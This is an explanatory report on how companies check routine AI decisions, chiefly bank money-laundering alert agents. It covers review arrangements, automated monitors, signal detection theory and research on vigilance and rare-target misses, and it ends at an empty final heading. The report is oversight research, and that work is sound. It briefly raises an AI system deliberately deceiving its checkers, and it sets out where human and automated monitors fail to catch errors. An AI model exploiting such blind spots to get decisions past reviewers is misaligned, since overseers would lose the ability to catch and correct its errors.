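# Human and automated monitoring of routine AI decisions in companies

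## Routine automated decisions and how companies check them

Companies make many routine decisions in bulk. A large bank decides thousands of times a day whether a payment looks like fraud. Insurers decide whether to pay small claims, and lenders decide whether applicants will repay. Companies increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make these decisions and rely on people to catch the mistakes. Most mistakes are ordinary, such as a misread document or an overlooked transfer. A system that deliberately deceived its checkers would need different defences. How well this arrangement works depends on how many mistakes people catch.

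Banks' handling of money-laundering alerts is an example of this process. Launderers pass criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where the money came from, so banks run software that monitors customers' transactions and raises an alert when something looks odd. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *AML and CFT in banking* (2021), lists typical signs: transactions that make no economic sense, unusual cash withdrawals, or several small transfers in place of one that would have crossed a reporting threshold. After an alert, an analyst collects the customer's identity documents, account history, login data and earlier alerts, and records their reasoning. The analyst then closes the alert, passes it up for deeper investigation or reports the customer to the authorities.

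Starling, a British bank, now uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to handle anti-money-laundering alerts from start to finish. The Paypers reported in *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) that the agent investigates an alert, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed its alert volumes, its false-positive rate or how much people review the agent's decisions. The banking-software supplier FIS sells an agent that only recommends a decision, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

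Most money-laundering alerts are closed because they are false; FIS cites a 2023 industry estimate that 90% to 95% are. By that estimate, a system that closed every alert without review would be right at least 90% of the time while missing all the actual money laundering among them.

A routine decision is one that a company makes many times under similar conditions, and where most cases have a predictable right answer. Handling alerts and scoring consumer loans are routine decisions, but choosing whether to enter a new country is not. Some routine cases are still hard. FIS gives the example of telling a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits that a customer deliberately keeps below the federal reporting threshold.

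### How far banks have moved this work to AI

The Omaha bank FNBO credits AI agents with halving the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The consultancy McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time in such investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. In the same report, a Commerzbank executive insists that all judgments stay with the bank's staff.

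Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design its agent, projects a larger reduction, of over 90%, in the time that first-level alert review takes. FIS also cites a figure that analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If both the forecast and this figure are roughly right, faster data-gathering alone cannot account for the reduction. Much of it must come from the time analysts now spend thinking about the case, so confirming a closure will be a rather different task from deciding on one.

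Other evidence suggests that the change is still patchy. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bain partner describes AI at most financial firms as experimental and confined to very narrow areas. An official of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, says in the same article that the technology to fully automate customer-identity checks already exists, but that banks must keep some minimum of human supervision. HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices, where much of the checking happens.

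Nearly all these numbers come from banks, suppliers and consultants, and they measure hours saved. The closest to a measure of quality is McKinsey's observation that agents' reports covered more of a checklist than analysts' reports did, but a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Business units, the risk function and internal audit

Large companies commonly divide checking into "three lines" rather than leaving it to the team that runs the system. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, revised this scheme in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026). The first line is the business units, which run the process and answer for its risks. The second is the risk function, often together with compliance. The risk function is separate from the business units and identifies, measures and limits risks. GRC Report's *Is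 Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* gives the current description of second-line roles as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which independently assesses the other two.

The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, divides responsibility for money laundering controls among three groups in its guidelines, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026). Business units identify and control the risks in their own work. A separate officer, who should hold no business-line responsibilities, tests samples of that work, reads exception reports and warns senior management or the board of serious failures. Internal audit then examines the whole arrangement, including the settings that determine when the software raises an alert.

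Those settings matter because some errors never reach a reviewer. Until early 2023, Starling screened its customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, one of the failings for which the Financial Conduct Authority fined it in 2024. An analyst reviewing alerts had little chance of noticing, because the missing names triggered no alerts. Catching the error required testing the system itself, and the regulator found that Starling had no formal method for doing so.

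AI puts strain on all three lines. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when a company replaces its front-line staff with developers and their models. Managers who could once rely on staff to use common sense now have to state their objectives precisely. The people meant to challenge the rules a model learns may be unable to read them, and auditors can no longer ask an employee why a customer was refused. Starling's audit trail and FIS's links from each statement to its source record partly address this last problem by giving reviewers something to check, provided they have time to open the links.

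### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose a company's automated system makes 10,000 routine decisions a day and its *error rate*, the share of those decisions that are wrong, is 1%. The company then has 100 errors a day to find.

A *reviewer* is a person who checks automated decisions before or after they take effect. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. A reviewer with a 50% detection rate catches 50 of every 100 wrong decisions.

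Reviewers also object to decisions that were right. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly flag, and because there are so many correct decisions, a small rate does a lot of damage. At 1%, our reviewer flags 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions. If every flag leads to a change, the reviewer has corrected 50 errors and created 99 new ones, and the day ends with 149 wrong decisions where the system alone would have left 100. With half the errors caught, the reviewer does more good than harm only if the false alarm rate stays below about 0.5%. (This rate is not the "false-positive rate" that banks quote for alerts, which is the share of *alerts* that prove innocent. In the example two thirds of the reviewer's flags are false, although the false alarm rate is only 1%.)

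The *override rate* is the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, here 149 in 10,000, or about 1.5%.

Starling and FIS have given no error rate for their agents, so it is unclear whether 1% is realistic, but a recent test shows that general-purpose models still make errors on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants. Some of that drop is expected because more answers mean more chances for an error. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent.

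These results can't be used to estimate an error rate for alerts, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which plays little part in reading an account history. Models are also improving quickly on the test, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The gap between the two scores matters more for a company, because a system that handles a test case correctly may still fail on a near copy of it the next day. A company therefore needs to keep checking a system even after a good trial result.

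### Four ways to check

Having a person approve each decision before it takes effect, as FIS requires, looks like the most thorough check, but it is expensive. Reviewing 10,000 cases at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for more than sixty people. At thirty seconds each, eleven people can do it in one shift, so a company that automated the work to save labour has a reason to prefer the shorter review.

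The value of a human check also depends on what the approver can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, from setups in which the machine hands over and the person makes the final choice. For example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. An analyst who sees a single recommendation and a confirm button is close to the position of a driver offered only one route. Chiodo and colleagues argue that people in this passive role may be especially prone to fatigue, undue trust in the machine and a lack of courage to stop it.

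Under the second arrangement, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. People in the field call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", and it is the minimum that the European Banking Authority official had in mind. If 10,000 decisions are spread evenly over 24 hours, one arrives every 8.6 seconds. Nobody can investigate an alert in that time, so in practice the watcher follows totals and warnings. The watcher may then notice that closures have doubled since the morning, but will usually miss a single wrong closure.

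A company can also review a sample of decisions after they are made. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% are wrong, reviewers who re-examine 500 of them will see about five errors, and even if they catch all five, 95 remain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), objects that the harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, but it is much better for measuring the error rate. Twenty days of such samples cover 10,000 decisions, enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, as long as the reviewers recognise the errors they see. If they recognise only half, they will report 0.5%, and the risk team will think the system makes half as many errors as it does.

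The last arrangement is to have an *automated monitor*, which is software that checks every decision another system makes and flags suspect ones. (The software that raises the original alerts watches customers, so it is not a monitor in this sense.) Suppose a monitor catches 80 of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It then sends 278 cases to people, a step known as *escalation*, and 20 errors go through unreviewed. If the reviewer recognises half of the 80 flagged errors, 40 get corrected. The reviewer would catch 50 by reading all 10,000 decisions at the same detection rate, but with the monitor they read less than 3% of them. Monitoring also takes resources, and McKinsey estimates that a bank may have to devote 30% to 50% of its network of agents to quality assurance and keeping decisions traceable.

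### What a low override rate means

Managers who want to know whether their reviewers are doing any good usually have one number to hand, the override rate. It is easy to collect, because the system logs every change. Unfortunately it mixes together the quality of the system and the quality of the checking:

override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct decisions × false alarm rate)

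The three companies below each make 10,000 decisions a day, and all three would report the same figure to their boards. For simplicity, we assume their reviewers raise no false alarms.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Decisions changed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 50 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 0.5% | 450 |

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure could mean that the recommendations were nearly always sound or that the officers had stopped questioning them. To find out which, someone has to establish the right answer independently, either by carefully re-examining a random sample of cases or by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many reviewers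 catch.

Without such a test, a company with a good system has particular reason to worry that its reviewers are missing errors. The EDPS warns that operators grow less vigilant when the system they watch seldom fails. Psychologists have also found in laboratory experiments that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

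## What theory predicts about checking for rare errors

Even a reviewer who pays full attention to every case and wants to make as few mistakes as possible will miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare, so a higher miss rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence, explains why. Psychologists have used the theory since the 1950s, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

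### Two bell curves of suspicion

An analyst who reviews alerts closed by an AI agent finishes each file with some level of suspicion that the closure was a mistake. Wrong closures usually leave more suspicion than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because an innocent customer can have a strange account history and a launderer can have a tidy one. The theory models suspicion in each group as a bell curve, with the curve for wrong closures further to the right. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width.

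The reviewer's *discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. At a d′ of 2, the average wrong decision looks more suspicious than about 98% of correct ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on both how detectable they are and the overseer's ability. The same analyst, for example, will probably have a higher d′ with the source documents open than with only the agent's summary.

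The *response threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. The detection rate is the part of the "wrong" curve beyond the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the part of the "correct" curve beyond it. A reviewer who lowers the threshold therefore catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Even specialists have confused a change in threshold with better discrimination. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes a 1961 symposium where one participant reported that practice had brought more detections and fewer false reports, and assumed that the observers had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained at the blackboard that the curves had moved apart. Stricter observers would have made fewer reports of both kinds.

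A company can calculate d′ from two rates that it can measure. The formula, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give it, is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The earlier example had a reviewer who caught 50% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct decisions. Those rates convert to 0 and −2.33, so the reviewer's d′ is 2.33. Accuracy alone would not reveal the threshold: in Benk and Miller's own experiment, AI recommendations shifted people's thresholds without significantly changing their accuracy.

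### The best threshold when errors are rare

To find the threshold that costs least on average, set zero at the peak of the "correct" curve and measure suspicion in standard deviations. The best threshold is then

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds that a case is correct, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. The formula comes from looking at a borderline case, where objecting and staying silent cost the same on average. A suspicion level of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. Setting that ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the threshold.

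Suppose d′ is 2 and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If half the decisions are wrong, β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the best threshold is 1, midway between the peaks. The ideal reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct decisions.

If only 1% of decisions are wrong, the odds that a case is correct are 99 to 1 and the best threshold rises to about 3.3. The peak of the "wrong" curve is at 2, so a typical error no longer looks suspicious enough to object to. In 10,000 decisions, the ideal reviewer now catches about 10 of the 100 errors and overturns about 5 correct decisions, which leaves 95 wrong decisions instead of 100. With the old threshold, the reviewer would have caught 84 errors but also overturned 1,571 correct decisions.

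Better discrimination makes a huge difference here. The table gives the detection rate of an ideal reviewer when both mistakes cost the same.

| d′ | Error rate 50% | Error rate 10% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | 49% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 80% | 61% |

Few companies would consider the two mistakes equally bad. A false alarm may take a colleague a few minutes to clear, while a missed case of money laundering can bring a fine. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that cancels the 99-to-1 odds, β returns to 1, and the reviewer with a d′ of 2 again catches 84% of errors. The 1,571 false alarms also return, so only about 5% of the flags are right and somebody has to work through the rest. The same formula gives the harm ratio at which a reviewer's threshold is right.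 For the reviewer with 50% detection and 1% false alarms, a miss would have to be about 6.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

When errors are rarer, the theory predicts that checkers will detect a smaller share of them and raise false alarms less often, while their ability to tell errors from correct decisions (d′) stays the same. A lower detection rate with no change in the false-alarm rate would count against the theory. The evidence so far mostly supports it. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute the extra misses mainly to threshold shifts.

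The calculation assumes that reviewers know the error rate and the costs. A reviewer who never learns which closures were wrong has to guess both. The calculation also treats the evidence as fixed, although an analyst chooses how long to look. Caruso and colleagues describe a model that adds a "quitting threshold", the time a person will search before deciding that nothing is there. An analyst who quits early may never open the document that contains the mistake, and will then miss it however willing they are to object.

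### When a check pays for itself

How long to look is partly a question of money. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth making if

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose each uncaught error costs a company $500, reviewers catch 60% of errors and a check costs $2 in staff time. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 = $3.00, which is more than it costs. At 0.1%, it saves only $0.30, so the company loses an average of $1.70 per check. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.67%. A company can do this calculation separately for different classes of decision, which is one way to set risk tiers.

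The loss is the hardest number to estimate. An average of $500 may include a few enormous losses, and some of the harm falls on customers and does not appear in the company's accounts. The detection rate is also unlikely to stay at 60% as errors become rarer. For an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, and a miss that costs ten times as much as a false alarm, detection falls from 44% at an error rate of 1% to 10% at 0.1%. The number of errors caught therefore falls by a factor of more than 40 when errors become ten times rarer, so a company that assumes a fixed detection rate will overestimate what it gains by checking a very reliable system.

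The reviewer faces a similar calculation. Suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss, or $50, through a smaller bonus or the risk of a reprimand, and would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort of a careful read. At an error rate of 1%, careful reading saves the reviewer only 30 cents on average, so they skim. They will read carefully only if more than 1.67% of decisions are wrong, while the company wants them to do so whenever more than 0.67% are. In general, as errors become rarer, reviewers stop reading carefully sooner than the company would like if they bear a smaller share of the losses than of the costs of checking.

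That condition probably holds in many offices, because missed errors are hard to see. A wrongly closed alert may never be discovered, while a wrongly reopened one reaches a colleague the same day. Reviewers who learn from this experience will also require stronger evidence before they intervene. Many people check carefully out of conscience or professional pride, and if reviewers with nothing at stake were as thorough as those with a lot to lose, incentives would explain little.

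### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Reviewers may lack the ability to check even when they have every reason to. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

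Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Banks may face the same problem, because a recruit who has only confirmed an agent's closures may never learn to recognize a bad one as well as an analyst who has investigated thousands of alerts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

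A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it has decided well. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, the person cannot repeat its work and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She recommended that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

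She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. AI agents that write reports may not fail obviously. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and a report on a wrong closure can be fluent and include citations.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

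Some of this applies better to a chemical plant than to a bank. A plant operator may have seconds to act, but a bank analyst can usually read the file before deciding on a doubtful alert. Checking a decision is also often much easier than making it, contrary to the assumption behind the "impossible task". An analyst who could not read 10,000 documents a day can still open one and see that an agent misread a date. Bainbridge's argument is stronger for cases that no single fact settles, such as whether a customer's cash deposits follow the seasons. The claim about lost skills is easier to test. It would be doubtful if people who had only ever monitored a system caught as many errors as people who still handled some cases themselves.

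### Complacency as a problem of attention

Bainbridge expected operators to stop watching a system closely once it had worked well for a long time. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, which means checking a machine less often or less closely because it is usually right. A related problem, *automation bias*, is following the machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself.

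In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain both complacency and bias through attention. They find that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to the manual tasks because the automated one seems to be going well. On this account, bank reviewers who also answer customers' calls should check less carefully than reviewers who do nothing else. If reviewers with no other duties became just as lax, competition for attention could not be the whole explanation.

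"Complacency" also implies a fault, but by the break-even formula it is often sensible to check a reliable system less. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the label on similar grounds, arguing that apparent complacency may result from complicated decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the operator's skill and the computer's design. One way to tell complacency from sensible saving of effort is to raise the stakes or the error rate and let reviewers know. Reviewers who were sensibly saving effort should then check more, unlike complacent ones.

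People may become complacent without reasoning about any of this. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces complacency. The model also reproduces the effects of varying the machine's reliability and of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

### Exhausted or bored?

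Detection also tends to fall as a monitoring session goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. They have argued for decades about whether the cause is exhaustion or boredom.

The exhaustion account, usually called resource theory, is that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Grier and colleagues (2003) contrasted it with the traditional view of monitoring as tedious but undemanding. The boredom account is that too little happens to keep the mind on the task, so attention drifts to other thoughts. When the task gets harder, resource theory predicts that detection will fall faster, while the boredom account predicts less boredom if the difficulty makes the task more engaging. *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (2008) reports a test of these predictions, in which researchers randomly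 assigned 176 people to look for signals that were either easy or hard to notice.

The evidence on how workload affects vigilance is mixed. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) lists studies in which heavier demands made the decline in vigilance worse, and others in which people did better with a second task or more varied material. Perhaps too much and too little demand both do harm, and a moderate load is best. One experiment found this, but the result does not always replicate.

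Resource theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters have seldom specified what runs out. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls it "at best a qualitative and vague model", and Helton and Russell (2015) concede that its supporters may not have tested it strictly enough. If promising a tired reviewer a reward revived them at once, that would seem to show that nothing had run out, but a defender could answer that people keep a reserve for when it matters. One version of the theory proposes a reserve of sugar stored in the brain.

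A third explanation, the opportunity-cost model, resembles the reviewer's calculation about effort. In this model, people have a steady supply of attention and constantly, unconsciously weigh whether something else would be a better use of it. Finding no errors for an hour makes the alternatives look better. The model predicts that rewards will slow the decline, so an equally steep decline under large rewards would count against it. The 2025 review reports that rewards help only briefly, which partially supports the model.

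The explanations also imply different failures in the reviewer. Exhaustion should make reviewers worse at telling errors from correct decisions, so that detections fall but false alarms do not. Reviewers who have come to expect no errors should need stronger evidence before flagging one, which lowers both detections and false alarms. Both also fall if reviewers have stopped looking. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many modern experiments cannot separate these cases, because false alarms are so rare from the start that they have no room to fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed this, and *The vigilance decrement* supports their objection that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research.

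Companies will have the same difficulty, because the ideal reviewer at a 1% error rate raised only about five false alarms in 10,000 decisions, far too few to show whether the number drops in the afternoon. Lapses can also look like poor judgment. Suppose a reviewer who normally catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct decisions starts approving half the files without reading them. The rates fall to 42% and 8%, and the formula gives a d′ of about 1.2, although d′ is still 2 for the files the reviewer reads. Training that reviewer to judge cases better would not fix the problem, but a log of opened files might reveal it.

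## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and long periods of monitoring

Laboratory experiments support the main prediction of signal detection theory, that people looking for rare targets demand stronger evidence before they report one. Detection also gets worse in long sessions, and when people have other work to do while a machine does the monitoring. Most of these experiments used images, gauges or sounds, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects in an office than to their size.

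### Mackworth's clock test

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a "Clock Test", in which a pointer moved around a dial in one-second steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants only had to press a button at each double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports that there were about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or roughly one in every 150 movements, and that a shift usually lasted two hours.

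The book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*.

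Early experimenters disagreed about whether tired observers become stricter about what they report as a signal or worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that the ability to tell them apart fell in most. The average effect size was 0.71, a fall of about 0.7 times the ordinary variation in the scores. Only four of the conditions combined a slow pace with letters, digits or other symbols, the combination nearest to office work. One of the four showed no fall, and the other three averaged 0.78. Even a "slow" experiment may present an event every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, while an analyst who spends three minutes on each file sees 20 an hour.

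File review also differs from the clock test because the evidence stays in view. A wrong date in a loan file remains on the page until the reviewer closes the file, whereas a double jump is over in a second. Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* that detection does not decline over a session when signals remain in view. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to people who watch live dashboards than to people who read files one at a time.

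In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their detection declined little or not at all, but it was far from perfect throughout. A company's reviewers could likewise be as accurate at five o'clock as at nine and still have a poor detection rate.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Mackworth's participants looked for the signals themselves, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied people supervising a machine that did this. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

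The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants with the changing one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design and 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The constant routine caught 14 of them for half of its group and 9 for the other half, and the changing routine switched between those two levels. People with the changing routine were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still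 did not reach the other group's level.

People's performance did not differ significantly whether the constant routine missed two malfunctions per block or seven. If rarity alone were the problem, people with only two failures to find should have done worse. The researchers concluded that the machine's steady performance had led people to form a fixed opinion of it. That may be right, but with 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of rarity.

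The instructions probably explain some of the neglect. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automatic, although they also warned that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups received the same instructions, so these cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they may have lowered detection in both. The routine was also much less reliable than a system a bank would trust to close alerts. The researchers suggested that complacency could do harm even at 99% reliability, but they did not test this.

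When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This supports the view that complacency results from competition for attention. But the experiment lasted two hours in total, and after a year of confirming an agent's closures, a reviewer's mind may wander even without other duties.

### Rare targets in visual search

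Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, which roughly imitated X-rayed luggage, and varied how often a tool was present. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (Wolfe's later review gives the lower rate as 2%.) With rare targets, people also raised fewer false alarms and were much quicker to answer that nothing was there.

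The speed suggested that people might have got used to pressing the "nothing there" button and pressed it before they could stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let participants correct their last answer, and the effect disappeared. If such slips fully explained the effect, it would pose little risk in offices, because an analyst can usually reopen a file. However, Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, point out that other researchers have failed to replicate the result and that Mitroff himself later published an experiment in which the effect occurred.

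Peltier and Becker's experiment suggests that many people stop looking too soon. They asked 141 students to look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, and the T was present in 10% of displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate. The correlation between search time and accuracy was 0.79, where 1 would mean that search time predicted accuracy perfectly. This fits the idea of a quitting threshold, though it doesn't prove that making the hasty students wait would have helped them.

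Detection rates also vary widely between individuals. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A company that knows its review team's average detection rate may therefore know little about how well the reviewer of a particular file detects rare targets.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and one with targets in about half of trials. The researchers calculated people's response thresholds and how well they distinguished targets from non-targets in both conditions.

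They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among participants, with a correction for small samples. For the response threshold, g was −1.80. This was calculated as common targets minus rare ones, so the negative value means that people had stricter thresholds when targets were rare. If thresholds follow a bell curve, a typical person looking for rare targets was stricter than about 96% of people looking for common ones. For discrimination, g was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This interval includes zero, so they found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets.

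Signal detection theory predicts this pattern. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study would probably find a g for the threshold between −3.50 and −0.10, a range from a huge shift to almost none. A company also can't put −1.80 into the formula for the best threshold, because g compares the shift with differences between people, while the formula uses the reviewer's own scale of suspicion.

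The shift was about 0.97 larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, although the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

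The smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias. Journals and researchers tend to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Small studies are noisy, so chance should scatter their results on both sides of the true value, but if those with weak results stayed unpublished, the rest would show larger shifts on average. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a likelier cause. They also had to leave out more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons because necessary data were missing. The true average shift may well be smaller than 1.80, but only a great many unpublished contrary results would reverse its direction.

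### Professionals and very rare targets

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far their thresholds moved, although students with nothing at stake might be more careless than people who check things for a living. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the most persuasive single experiment, which took place in a hospital. Radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same 100 cases to the hospital's normal work over many months. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, and the added cases hardly changed how rare cancer was.

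In normal work, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate when half of the cases showed cancer. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The cases were identical, so the difference cannot be due to harder images. But normal work differs from reading a set of test cases in ways other than rarity, such as interruptions and the knowledge that a patient is waiting. Wolfe reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

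*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

There is little evidence on targets rarer than 1%. Most of the conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, partly because at a rate of 0.1% a participant would have to complete 30,000 trials to meet 30 targets. Caruso and colleagues found that larger drops in the target rate went with larger threshold shifts, at about 0.05 of g for each percentage point. By that estimate, going from 1% to 0.1% would have almost no effect on the threshold, whereas the theory predicts a large effect because the odds change tenfold. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted mostly to rates of 2% to 5%, so it can't show which prediction is right for rarer targets.

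Mitroff and Biggs overcame the shortage of trials by using data from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of item appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted only 27% of these. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

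These figures show how rare each *kind* of illegal item was, not how rare illegal items were overall. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Companies may face the same problem if, for example, an overall error rate of 1% consists mostly of misread dates, with an occasional missed link to a sanctioned person. Reviewers might become good at catching misread dates and still overlook the missed link that brings a fine.

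An error that nobody has thought to look for is even harder to spot. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a chest scan for small lung nodules. Researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the scan, and only four of the radiologists reported it.

### When people widen their idea of an error

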